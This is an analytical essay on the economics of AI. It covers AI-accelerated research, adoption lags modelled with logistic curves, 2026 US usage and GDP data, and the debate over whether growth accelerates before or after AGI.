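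Some steps of research may be hard to automate, especially choosing which questions to pursue. The ceiling formula for production also applies to research. If AI does 90 percent of research tasks and human researchers all move to the other 10 percent, research output can rise at most tenfold with an elasticity of zero, or about 370-fold with Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61. Even a tenfold increase would be a large acceleration, but sustaining it would require AI to keep taking over the remaining tasks.

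Cunningham and colleagues add that AI may help with only some of the algorithms that go into a model. If two processes are both necessary and AI cuts the cost of one to almost nothing, the other soon accounts for nearly all the cost, and the acceleration proves temporary. In a METR note (2026), two of these researchers write that the evidence for any of these obstacles is not overwhelming and that they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

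### How much AI speeds up research so far

In 2026, AI companies began to publish internal figures. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code. In a March poll of 130 research employees, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. On a fixed test of making training code run faster, the model achieved a 52-fold speedup, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup.

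The evidence on research judgment is weaker. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path and asked its models what to do next. An AI judge preferred the model's suggestion 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. The test shows improvement over time, but it does not show that AI has better judgment than people, because all the cases were human mistakes.

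OpenAI reports similar results. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August 2026 its research organization used 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for each workday of human labor. Researchers were also running more experiments than ever, though OpenAI also had more compute. High-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' work, and people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures because the work that is hardest to automate takes up a growing share of researchers' time.

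Estimates differ on how much AI progress would speed up if researchers worked several times as fast. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that making researchers five times as fast would be enough. If that is right, a true fourfold gain would nearly double the pace of AI progress. A forecaster who had expected AGI in ten years at the old pace would then expect it in a little more than five.

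Cunningham and colleagues compare the productivity figures with the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. They measure AI by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They estimate that each doubling of research effort has doubled algorithmic efficiency, and that a 1 percent gain in efficiency raises the index by 0.065 points. Raising the index by one point therefore takes a gain in efficiency of about 15 percent, so for acceleration to sustain itself, each point must raise research productivity by about 15 percent. From the gains that engineers report, they estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9 percent since the launch of coding agents, or three fifths of the threshold. Their calculation is rough, since it relies on self-reports and holds compute fixed, but they also see signs that the productivity gain per point has been rising.

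## The delay between what AI can do and what it is used for

Faster AI research brings forward the date when AI can do a job, but people keep doing the job until employers switch. If AI can read X-rays as well and as cheaply as a radiologist in 2030, but does not read most X-rays until 2042, the adoption lag for that task is 12 years.

AGI forecasts usually set no limit on cost, so a modeler has to add any wait for lower prices to the forecast date before starting the adoption lag. This step is unnecessary for the scenarios in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, where a capability counts as achieved only if AI can do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Respondents also read that regulation, social norms and integration problems could delay use after a capability is achieved.

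### Causes of the delay

Cost still matters after AI becomes competitive for a typical user. A small clinic that needs ten X-ray readings a week may save too little to pay for installing the system. A large hospital would save more, but it has to connect the AI to its records, decide who checks the results, and change what its radiologists do. The law may require a licensed doctor to sign each report, and an insurer may refuse to cover mistakes that the AI makes on its own. Even without these obstacles, doctors and patients may not trust the system until they have seen it work elsewhere. Physical tasks involve a further delay because someone has to build and install the robots.

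Some of these delays overlap and others follow one another. If approval takes three years and installation takes two, the hospital waits five years, or three if it can install the system while the regulator decides. Better AI could shorten the installation, for instance by writing the software that connects the system to the hospital's records, but it would do much less to speed up approval.

### How growth models treat the lag

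Korinek and colleagues include the delay explicitly. One S-shaped curve gives the share of tasks that AI affects, and a separate one gives how often firms use AI on those tasks. A forecaster can therefore combine very capable AI with slow adoption. Both are logistic curves, and the one for use has the form

*u* = *U* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *m*)))

Here *U* is the eventual level of use, *m* is the year when use reaches half that level, and *k* sets how fast use rises. Use goes from 10 to 90 percent of its eventual level in 4.4/*k* years. It rises slowly at first, when few firms have experience that others can copy, and slows again when few firms are left to switch.

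*GATE* has no adoption curve. In the model, AI does a task once the planner has enough chips to run it. The delay comes mainly from adjustment costs, which are the extra cost of building chips and other capital quickly. These can represent the time it takes to install equipment, but they are a poor way to model delays caused by licensing rules or distrust. Raising them to imitate slow adoption would also postpone AGI.

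In Hanson's model and in Jones and Tonetti's, a machine takes over work as soon as it becomes cheaper than a person, so neither model includes the delay. But Jones and Tonetti's historical rate of automation already reflects how slowly firms adopted earlier machines. Adding a delay to a projection that uses that rate would count it twice.

### AGI in 2032 at three speeds of adoption

Suppose AGI arrives at the start of 2032. Firms have been using less capable AI for years, so 10 percent of AGI's eventual use is already in place. Full use multiplies output by ten, and output would grow 2 percent a year without AI. If every percentage point of use raises output by the same proportion, then, leaving out a constant,

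ln *Y* = 0.02*t* + ln(10) × *u*

where *u* goes from 0 to 1. The growth rate in logs, meaning with continuous compounding, is

*g* = 0.02 + 2.303 × *k* × *u*(1 − *u*)

Now suppose use takes 25 years to go from 10 to 90 percent, which makes *k* equal to 4.394/25, or 0.176. Growth reaches 10 percent when the AI term adds 0.08. That requires *u*(1 − *u*) to be 0.198, which first happens when *u* is 0.271. Use rises from 10 to 27.1 percent in

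[ln(0.271/0.729) − ln(0.1/0.9)] / 0.176 = 6.9 years

Growth therefore passes 10 percent around the start of 2039. The same steps give the other rows.

| Years for use to go from 10% to 90% | Growth passes 10% | Growth passes 30% | Peak growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Around the start of 2031 | Second half of 2032 | 53%, in 2034 |
| 25 | Around the start of 2039 | Never | 12%, in 2044 |
| 40 | Never | Never | 8%, in 2052 |

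If adoption takes five years, growth reaches 10 percent about a year before AGI, because it gets there when AI use is only 4 percent of its eventual level. If adoption takes 25 years, growth gets there seven years after AGI. If it takes 40 years, AGI still makes the economy ten times larger, but too gradually for growth ever to reach 10 percent.

Annual growth peaks at 0.02 + 2.53/*T* when adoption is half complete, where *T* is the number of years adoption takes to rise from 10 to 90 percent. In this example, growth can exceed 10 percent only if *T* is below about 32, and 30 percent only if *T* is below about nine.

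The level of use when AGI arrives matters as much as the speed of adoption. If only 1 percent of eventual use were in place at that point, growth in the 25-year case would pass 10 percent in 2052 instead of 2039. The example also leaves out reinvestment, which could make growth faster and longer-lasting. Bottleneck tasks would instead make growth slower at first, since more of the rise in output would come near the end of adoption.

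### How quickly earlier technologies spread

*Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957) made the logistic curve a standard tool for studying adoption. Zvi Griliches fitted a curve for each state to the share of corn land planted with higher-yielding hybrid seed. In Iowa, the share went from 10 to 90 percent in about four years in the 1930s. Alabama did not reach 10 percent until the late 1940s, largely because breeders had to develop varieties for each region and seed companies entered the most profitable markets first. Farmers also switched faster where the new seed raised their profits more.

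Electric motors spread much more slowly. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) notes that they supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in US factories in 1899, almost two decades after the first central power stations opened. Their share reached half around 1920. A logistic curve through those two points rises from 10 to 90 percent in about 30 years, close to the limit for 10 percent growth in the example above.

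Farmers could plant hybrid seed in the same fields with the same equipment, but factory owners had to rebuild their factories to get the full benefit of electricity. In steam-powered factories, one large engine drove every machine through shafts and belts, and many owners at first replaced only the engine. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor, which let owners arrange machines in the order of the work. David linked about half of the acceleration in US manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s to the spread of these motors.

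Farm machinery also spread slowly. Only 4 percent of American farms had tractors by 1920, according to Arena Magazine's *The Diffusion Dilemma*, though mechanizing farms eventually raised US GDP by 8 percent.

The most commonly cited average comes from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, 2010), which studied 15 technologies in 166 countries. Countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, with shorter lags for newer technologies. The 45-year figure measures how long a technology took to arrive in a country, rather than how long it then took to spread there, and the sample includes many poor countries. It is therefore the wrong value for *T* in a model of a rich economy.

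Reorganization can also distort the growth statistics. Suppose a firm that makes 100 units a year assigns some of its staff to redesigning its work around AI, and output falls to 95. Statisticians record a fall in productivity because they don't count the new design as something the firm produced. When output later rises to 110, they overstate the productivity gain because they don't count the design as an input either. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, 2021) describes this pattern. It found that US TFP at the end of 2017 would be 15.9 percent above the official level if the hidden investment that accompanied computers and software were counted. If firms made similar investments in AI, growth in official GDP could reach a given threshold later than growth in everything the economy produces.

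### How much firms and workers use AI in 2026

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The share saying yes rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). In November 2025 the bureau widened the question from using AI to produce goods or services to using it in any business function (Federal Reserve 2026), and the share jumped to about 18 percent. By early October 2026 it had reached 24.6 percent, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the same survey by the consultancy Kent Applied. That was slightly more than businesses had predicted in the winter and spring, when 20 to 23 percent expected to be using AI within six months (Census Bureau 2026, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*).

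Other sources give much higher figures, mostly because they count different things. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) uses data from the payments company Ramp and reports that more than half of businesses paid for AI in September 2026. But *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) points out that this figure, 55.9 percent, covers only the businesses in Ramp's transaction data. Large firms are also more likely to use AI. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) calculates from the Census data that 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees use it. Counting workers instead of firms therefore gives a higher share. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) found that about 18 percent of firms but 41 percent of workers used AI at the end of 2025.

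A growth model needs the share of work that AI does, which is far smaller than the share of firms that use AI, because a firm counts as a user if one employee drafts advertisements with a chatbot. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69 percent of firms use AI, but that the executives use it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. In the Census Bureau working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), 57 percent of the firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions, and two thirds use it only to help people with tasks, not to replace them.

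The most useful figures for a growth model come from a quarterly survey of workers by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* summarizes the survey. The table compares the survey's figures with the Census figure.

| Measure of US AI use | Earlier value | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI in any function | 17.3% (November 2025) | 24.6% (early October 2026) |
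| Workers using generative AI for work in the past week | 28.2% (Q3 2024) | 39.2% (Q2 2026) |
| Work hours in which workers use generative AI | 4.1% (around Q3 2024) | 6.3% (Q2 2026) |
| Work hours saved by generative AI | 1.6% (around Q3 2024) | 2.2% (Q2 2026) |

A modeler who used the share of firms using AI as the share of work done with AI would overstate the latter about fourfold, and the time saved elevenfold. If workers had turned all of the time saved into extra output, the rise in hours saved would have added about 0.2 percentage points a year to growth, assuming a labor share of 60 percent. The hours saved are workers' own estimates and don't capture improvements in quality.

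If each measure follows a logistic curve toward 100 percent at its recent pace, the share of firms using AI would take about 9 years to go from 10 to 90 percent, the share of hours worked with AI about 17 years, and the share of hours saved about 24 years. AI is spreading more than three times as fast as electric motors did by the first measure, but only slightly faster by the last. These estimates are rough because each uses two data points less than two years apart. AI also improved greatly in that time, so the estimates mix adoption with progress in capability and could change quickly.

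### Whether AGI would spread faster

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread like earlier general-purpose technologies, however fast it improves. In Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, AI passes through four stages: researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, early users try them, and then organizations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that many of these limits lie outside AI systems, so better AI can't remove them. Air traffic control, for instance, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology even though the costs of not modernizing are enormous.

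They also argue that AI often speeds up steps that were not holding work back. Earlier software has already made many routine steps efficient, while regulation protects the slow ones from change. Both sides in a legal dispute may use AI to produce more documents without settling it any sooner.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment, when people get access to a technology, from diffusion, when they change how they work. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but apparently took another year to reach 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI added models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on a given day. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant access probably makes diffusion slightly faster, and that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

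The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues the opposite in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He thinks AI's use is limited because it still lacks the abilities needed for most jobs, especially learning on the job, and that people wrongly blame slow diffusion. Patel quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled immigrants start working in a new economy without waiting decades for it to reorganize, and that AGI could do the same. An AI worker could read a company's documents and messages in minutes. It could also be less risky to hire than a person, because employers can't easily tell which people will be good, but they could run another copy of an AI that had already done the job well. By this argument, AGI would spread like hybrid seed, because employers could put it into existing jobs.

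AI could also help with its own adoption. In a podcast from Epoch AI, Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman suggest that a company without the software to fit AI into its work could ask the AI to write it. Many people try AI once, find that it fails, and never return, but a chatbot could review their past requests and tell them when it can do something they asked for. If a firm kept paying people for work that AI could do, investors could buy the firm and cut the staff, or a competitor could offer the same service for less.

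The comparison with immigrants is strongest for jobs that a newcomer can start right away. It is weaker for medicine, where foreign doctors may spend years getting a local license. An AI doctor would face similar rules, and it is not settled who would be liable for its mistakes. Unlike immigrants, AI also needs robots to do physical work. Competition would reduce delays that come from habit or poor management, but new firms would need the same permits and robots as existing ones.

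The 2026 data fit both arguments. Narayanan and Kapoor would predict wide but shallow use because organizations change slowly, and Patel would predict it because AI can't yet do whole jobs. Tabarrok reports that 95.7 percent of firms saw no effect of AI on their employment over six months, which suggests that few employers yet treat AI as a substitute for a new hire. The evidence favors slow diffusion for AI that assists people, but it is much less informative about AI that could do a whole job unaided.

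Software development gives some indication of how fast adoption might be then. As described earlier, OpenAI's researchers already rely heavily on AI agents, so adoption can be fast where AI is capable and employers want it. But AI companies know the technology better than most employers, and writing code requires no license or robot. Similar speed is plausible for other computer work with few legal restrictions. Hospitals, construction and transport could take decades to adopt AI, as factories did to adopt electric motors. If people can't easily replace what those industries produce, slow adoption there could delay the growth date even if most office work switches to AI within a few years.

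## Whether growth accelerates before or after AGI

Slow adoption can delay fast growth until years after AGI. But if AI does much of the economy's work before it can do all of it, fast growth could come sooner, possibly before AGI. Which comes first depends on how strong these two effects are and on how a forecaster defines AGI and acceleration.

Suppose AI can do all remote work in 2032 and all work, including physical work, in 2036. Growth first passes 4 percent in 2031, 10 percent in 2034 and 30 percent in 2037.

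| Growth threshold | Gap if AGI means all remote work | Gap if AGI means all work |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | −1 year | −5 years |
| 10% | 2 years | −2 years |
| 30% | 5 years | 1 year |

Two forecasters could agree on every event in this scenario and still give opposite answers.

The date of a "measurable" acceleration is also ambiguous. The true growth rate may pass a threshold months before statisticians publish a figure above it, and it may take several more years to tell the higher rate from a normal upswing. These dates could be many years apart for a threshold of 4 percent, but they would probably be close together for 10 percent, because rich countries rarely grow that fast.

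### Christiano's criterion

AI safety researchers call the transition to a world transformed by very advanced AI "takeoff". Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that takeoff would probably be slow, meaning that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. The research group AI Impacts quotes a companion prediction that output would double over eight years before it doubled over two. Even slow takeoff would be fast by historical standards, since output that doubles in four years grows by 19 percent a year.

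The essay *A slow takeoff might still look fast* illustrates this with an economy whose output is the sum of what people and AI produce. AI output triples every year, and in the table, human output grows by 3 percent a year.

| Time | AI output as a share of human output | World growth over the past year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years before AI matches people | 1.4% | 4% |
| 3 years before | 4% | 6% |
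| 2 years before | 12% | 11% |
| 1 year before | 34% | 24% |
| AI matches people | 100% | 53% |
| 1 year after | 291% | 102% |

Output more than doubles in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins, so this economy meets Christiano's criterion for slow takeoff. Yet growth rises from 4 percent to over 50 percent in four years, which would still feel fast. The result also depends on how quickly AI output grows. If AI output quadrupled each year, world output would rise by only about 67 percent in the four years before the first one-year doubling, and the economy would not meet the criterion.

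Christiano's criterion compares two growth rates and does not include an AGI date. If AI in this example can replace people because it can do all their work, AGI arrived before the table begins, and growth took years to rise because there was too little computing power to run many digital workers. If AI instead produces a lot of value from a limited set of tasks, growth could pass 10 percent well before AGI. Meeting the criterion is therefore evidence that growth is gradual, but not that it accelerated before AGI.

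### The case for growth first

Growth will accelerate first only if AI weaker than AGI does valuable work, attracts enough investment to do that work on a large scale, and raises output before AGI arrives.

Christiano argued that growth would accelerate before AGI because a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself. Someone should therefore build AI slightly worse than AGI before AGI, and he expected this weaker AI to produce growth almost as fast as AGI would. Weaker AI clearly has come first, so the dispute is about how valuable its work is and how long it has to affect the economy before AGI arrives.

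Davidson's estimates give a rough length for that period. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a summary of his model, he guesses that training AGI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI that can readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, closing that gap takes four years. But the weaker AI also helps with AI research, and the more it helps, the sooner AGI arrives and the less time the weaker AI has to change the rest of the economy.

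The investment case relies on the growth of AI revenue. In their 2025 podcast for Epoch AI, Sevilla and Edelman said that AI companies earned tens of billions of dollars a year and were roughly tripling their revenue each year. They thought revenue could double every year until 2030, to several hundred billion dollars, and that this would already double the usual economic growth rate of about 2 percent. They also thought it plausible that spending on chips, chip factories and other infrastructure would reach trillions of dollars a year, and projected economic growth of 10 percent a year by 2035.

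AI revenue alone would not be enough to double US growth. The US economy produces about $34 trillion a year, so adding two percentage points to its growth takes almost $700 billion of extra output every year. A rise in AI revenue from $300 billion to $600 billion would supply less than half of that, even if customers cut no other spending to pay for AI. The rest would have to come from investment in infrastructure, or from customers producing much more with AI than they pay for it.

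How quickly output responds is the least certain part of the argument. In GATE, growth exceeds 20 percent when AI can do 30 percent of tasks, but this result depends on investment far above actual levels. In the example with AGI in 2032, growth passed 10 percent before AGI only when adoption took five years.

### The case for AGI first

The best-known case against using growth to track AI progress is *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. He argues that new AI capabilities would speed up growth only after a delay, and that other effects of AI could come sooner. He was mainly concerned with a "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI.

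He describes several ways this could happen before growth speeds up:

- **The first AGI is expensive.** A human-level system might cost $10,000 per hour of thought. A developer or government could afford it for a few important decisions, but few employers could.
- **Products take years to reach the economy.** Companies have to design and test new machines, build factories and compete with established firms. Political or military uses could take less time.
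- **Governments hoard the technology.** In a cold war between superpowers, most advanced AI research might not be for sale.
- **Research outruns adoption.** By the time one generation of technology has spread widely enough to raise growth, AI may have produced several better ones. World growth could then jump from 3 to 300 percent a year without ever being near 30.

The price in the first example is more than 300 times an ordinary worker's wage of $30 an hour. If the cost of running the same AI fell by a factor of four each year, as in the conservative estimate by Genewein and colleagues, AGI would exist for a little over four years before it became cheaper than that worker.

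Kokotajlo also gives a historical parallel. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world growth did not really pick up until around 1850. He cautions against relying heavily on such analogies.

Not all of these scenarios put AGI before faster growth. In some, people misuse AI that is weaker than AGI, so the point of no return could come before both AGI and faster growth. In the scenario with the expensive system, AGI clearly comes before any acceleration, but Kokotajlo imagines that world output then doubles in four years before it doubles in one, which would meet Christiano's criterion. He also accepts that growth could speed up years before the point of no return. His argument shows that growth is an unreliable signal of AI progress, but not that growth is likely to accelerate only after AGI.

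AI developers could lengthen the delay between AGI and faster growth by using their best systems internally. A developer with a limited number of chips has to divide them between selling AI work to customers and running its own research, and it may keep much of the computing power for research if that brings a better model sooner. This research would add little to measured GDP, because statisticians value research that a company does for itself at what it costs. If AI did the work of 10,000 researchers on $1 billion of computing, statisticians would record about $1 billion of investment. But developers also have strong reasons to sell access early, because they need revenue or investors' money to buy chips, and competitors may release similar systems.

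### What GDP misses and what it counts early

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts, acknowledges in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* that they have no separate entry for AI. The paper's main statistical model links AI to higher productivity, but the results become less robust under a different assumption about when AI became widespread.

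Falling prices can hide growth in services, where statisticians often infer output from revenue. Suppose a translation company handles 10 documents at $10 each. The next year, AI lets it handle 20 documents at $4 each. Its revenue falls from $100 to $80, but its output has doubled. Statisticians record the doubling if the official price index reflects the 60 percent price cut, but they record a 20 percent fall in output if the index shows no change in price.

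New and free services cause similar problems. Someone who gets tax advice from a free chatbot and spends the $50 they saved on a restaurant meal has both the advice and the meal, but GDP includes only the meal. A new product has no price from the year before, so price indexes usually miss the benefit of its introduction. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) add in a Federal Reserve note, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, that many firms use AI as an input to other products, which spreads its contribution across the economy. Statisticians also miss much of the effort that firms put into reorganizing, as in the productivity J-curve described earlier.

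Most of these errors make official growth figures too low and would delay the date when they pass a threshold. The errors could easily hide an extra half a percentage point of growth, but they are much less likely to hide ten points unless most of the benefits of AI are free.

Building data centers can raise GDP before AI makes anyone more productive. US GDP rises by less than the amount spent, because much of the equipment is imported. If an American company imports $100 million of servers, statisticians add $100 million to investment and subtract $100 million for imports, leaving GDP unchanged.

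The economist Jason Furman (2026) estimated the effect in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, using the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy. He puts spending on data centers and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, 1.3 percentage points of this were above the earlier trend, but imports made up about one point. In his simulation, the buildout had raised GDP by about 0.3 percent since mid-2024, or by 0.6 percent including the accompanying rise in stock prices. The larger figure amounts to less than 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year. Furman describes this as the result of one model, not as definitive. In the same model, growth would fall by about half a percentage point the following year if the boom ended and the stock gains disappeared.

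Imports cancel out for the world, because another country produces them. The above-trend US spending equals about 0.4 percent of world output, so it could have added roughly 0.2 points a year to world growth if it displaced no other production. A forecast of world growth should therefore include most of the buildout, but a forecast of US growth should include only about a quarter of it.

### How long it takes to recognize faster growth

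Quarterly growth rates are noisy. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows annualized US growth of 0.1 percent in the first quarter of 2025, 4 percent in the second and 0.2 percent in the fourth. An annualized rate is how much the economy would grow in a year if it kept up that quarter's pace.

Revisions add to the uncertainty because they can move a quarter's growth across a 4 percent threshold weeks after the first announcement. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the estimate of growth for that quarter from 3.4 percent to 4.3 percent. *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* put second-quarter growth at 1.5 percent, which the bureau later raised to 2.2 percent.

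Annual figures are steadier, but they also vary with the business cycle. Suppose normal growth averages 2 percent a year with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, which is roughly how much US growth has varied. To tell a higher average growth rate *g* from normal growth at the usual 5 percent significance level, an economist needs about

(1.96 × 2 / (*g* − 2))² years

of data if each year's growth is independent of the last. Good years tend to follow good years, however, which makes the wait longer. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.3 between one year's growth and the next.

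| Average growth | Years needed if years are independent | Years needed if booms persist |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 16 | 28 |
| 4% | 4 | 7 |
| 5% | 2 | 3 |
| 6% | 1 | 1 |

By this test, ruling out a strong business cycle would take four to seven years of 4 percent growth. The upper end of that range seems safer, because US growth exceeded 4 percent in every year from 1997 to 2000 and then fell to about 1 percent in 2001. A single year of 6 percent growth after a recession would not be conclusive either, since the US economy grew about that fast in 2021 as it recovered from the pandemic.

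The time needed to detect faster growth also depends on the rate assumed to be normal. US growth has averaged 3.1 percent since 1947, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). It would take 19 years to distinguish 4 percent growth from that average, even if each year's growth were independent of the others. The 3.1 percent average includes decades when the workforce grew faster, so 2 percent is a better baseline now.

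A forecaster who wants people to recognize promptly that growth has accelerated should therefore use a growth threshold of at least 6 percent, sustained for two years outside a recovery. Financial markets might react sooner, because interest rates can rise when investors expect faster growth.

### The US record to late 2026

The United States is a good place to look for early effects because its companies develop many of the leading AI models and its official statistics are frequent and detailed. The productivity figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs, Third Quarter 2026, Revised* (2026) and cover businesses outside farming.

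| US measure | Latest figure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth in the third quarter of 2026, annual rate | 4.3% | 3.1% average since 1947 |
| GDP growth over the year to that quarter | About 2.2% | 2.0% expected in the medium run |
| Labor productivity growth in that quarter, annual rate | 4.9% | 3.6% in the first estimate |
| Labor productivity growth over the year to that quarter | 2.4% | 2.2% a year since 1947 |
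| Labor productivity growth a year since late 2019 | 2.3% | 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019 |

The latest quarter was strong, but growth over the whole year was ordinary. (The 2.2 percent combines the four quarterly rates, one of which predates the September revisions.)

AI investment contributed to the strong quarter, though less than the headlines suggested. Brown attributes the upward revision to the AI buildout, software and consumer spending. But Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that imports of computers and chips subtracted about as much from growth as investment in computers and software added, so they offset most of the direct boost. Soto and colleagues find that AI-related spending added meaningfully to growth from 2025 to early 2026, but that the net effect varied widely from quarter to quarter as imports rose and fell.

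Productivity is a better test of whether AI is doing useful work. It has grown 0.8 percentage points a year faster since late 2019 than in the previous business cycle. But much of that period came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the latest annual rate is no higher than the 2.7 percent reported for 2024 in Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025). *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, concludes that AI's effect on aggregate productivity appears small so far and that the recent pickup probably has earlier causes.

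Industry data also give no clear evidence that AI has raised productivity growth. Soto and colleagues compare sectors by how much of their work AI could affect. The most exposed, such as finance and information, have faster productivity growth, but they also did before generative AI. A widening difference between sectors would be better evidence of an AI effect. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*, reports that Goldman Sachs found no meaningful economy-wide relationship but did find gains of about 30 percent in two specific uses. In a survey of US executives, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, found that measured productivity gains were smaller than the gains executives perceived.

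A falling labor share is a possible sign of automation. The labor share fell to 52.7 percent in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. (This figure covers only nonfarm businesses, so it is not comparable with the 60 percent used in earlier examples.) But higher profit margins can also lower the labor share, and profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose by 18.7 percent over the year.

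AI capabilities advanced much faster than any of these measures. Carollo and colleagues cite the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as an example of AI speeding up research. In 2025, Sevilla and Edelman discussed whether AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis, a central problem in number theory, within five years. A proof found with AI followed in November 2026.

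### What the record implies about the order

Rapid AI progress alongside ordinary economic growth fits the view that AGI comes first better than the view that growth accelerates first. It also weighs against an argument Kokotajlo had heard and criticized, that anyone who gave transformative AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2032 should also give nearly a 50 percent chance to world growth of 8 percent a year by 2025. World growth in 2025 was about 3 percent, yet AI progress since then has made early dates for AGI more plausible.

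Past data do not show which comes first, because neither has happened. AI cannot yet do all the work that people do, especially physical work, and growth has not passed 10 percent. In the economy where AI output triples every year, growth is still only 4 percent four years before AI matches people's output. If that economy needed AGI only for its last few tasks, growth would accelerate before AGI arrived, but the economy's statistics in that 4 percent year would look much like those of 2026.

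The definition of AGI also affects which order is more likely. If AGI means AI that can do all remote work, it could arrive while hospitals, builders and factories still work much as they do now, so AGI seems more likely to come before 10 percent growth. If AGI must also be able to do every physical job, it would arrive later. AI and robots that can do most work but not all could plausibly raise growth to 10 percent before then, especially if the last tasks to be automated are unimportant for output.

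The 2026 data are more informative the sooner one expects AGI. If AGI arrives in 2029, growth would have to rise from about 2 percent to more than 10 percent within roughly two years to accelerate before AGI, which would require much faster adoption than surveys show. Ordinary growth in 2026 is expected under both accounts if AGI arrives in 2040.

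## Scenario models that trace output and wages from an assumed AGI date

A scenario model assumes a path for AI, without assigning it a probability, and traces the resulting output and wages. Wages help explain the growth results because output starts growing much faster when workers are no longer scarce, which is also when their pay is most at risk.

### Tasks ranked by complexity

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide work into steps much smaller than the tasks in a job description, such as recalling a theory or reading a student's expression. New jobs combine the same steps in new ways, so the list of steps never has to grow. They rank the steps by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the computing power a machine needs. At any time, machines can do every step below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises exponentially.

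If the brain's finite capacity limits how complex human work can be, AGI arrives when the automation frontier reaches that limit, and the modeler sets the date by choosing how far away the limit is. Without a limit, people always have some work left to do, and AGI never arrives. Korinek and Suh took their dates from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who suggested in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away.

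| Scenario | Share of tasks that only people can do | Growth of output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrinks by 1% a year, never reaches zero | About 2% a year | Grow almost as fast as output |
| AGI in 20 years | Reaches zero in year 20 | Rises to 18% a year | Grow slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| AGI in 5 years | Reaches zero in year 5 | Rises to 18% a year, sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |

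The model focuses on cognitive work and assumes that all output comes from it, so it leaves out physical jobs, such as roof repair, that people could keep doing after AI has mastered office work. It therefore suits a forecast of AI that can also do physical work.

The model does not depend on how likely each scenario is, but Korinek (2023) personally gave each of the three a probability above 10 percent in *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine. In slides from October 2024, JVI's *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI*, he shortened the fast scenario to three to five years and still put all three above 10 percent.

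### The race between automation and capital

Wages in this model depend on whether people build machines as fast as machines become able to do new tasks. One unit of capital does the same work as one unit of labor on any task that machines can do. If machines can do a share *f* of tasks, labor stays scarce as long as capital per worker exceeds

*f* / (1 − *f*)

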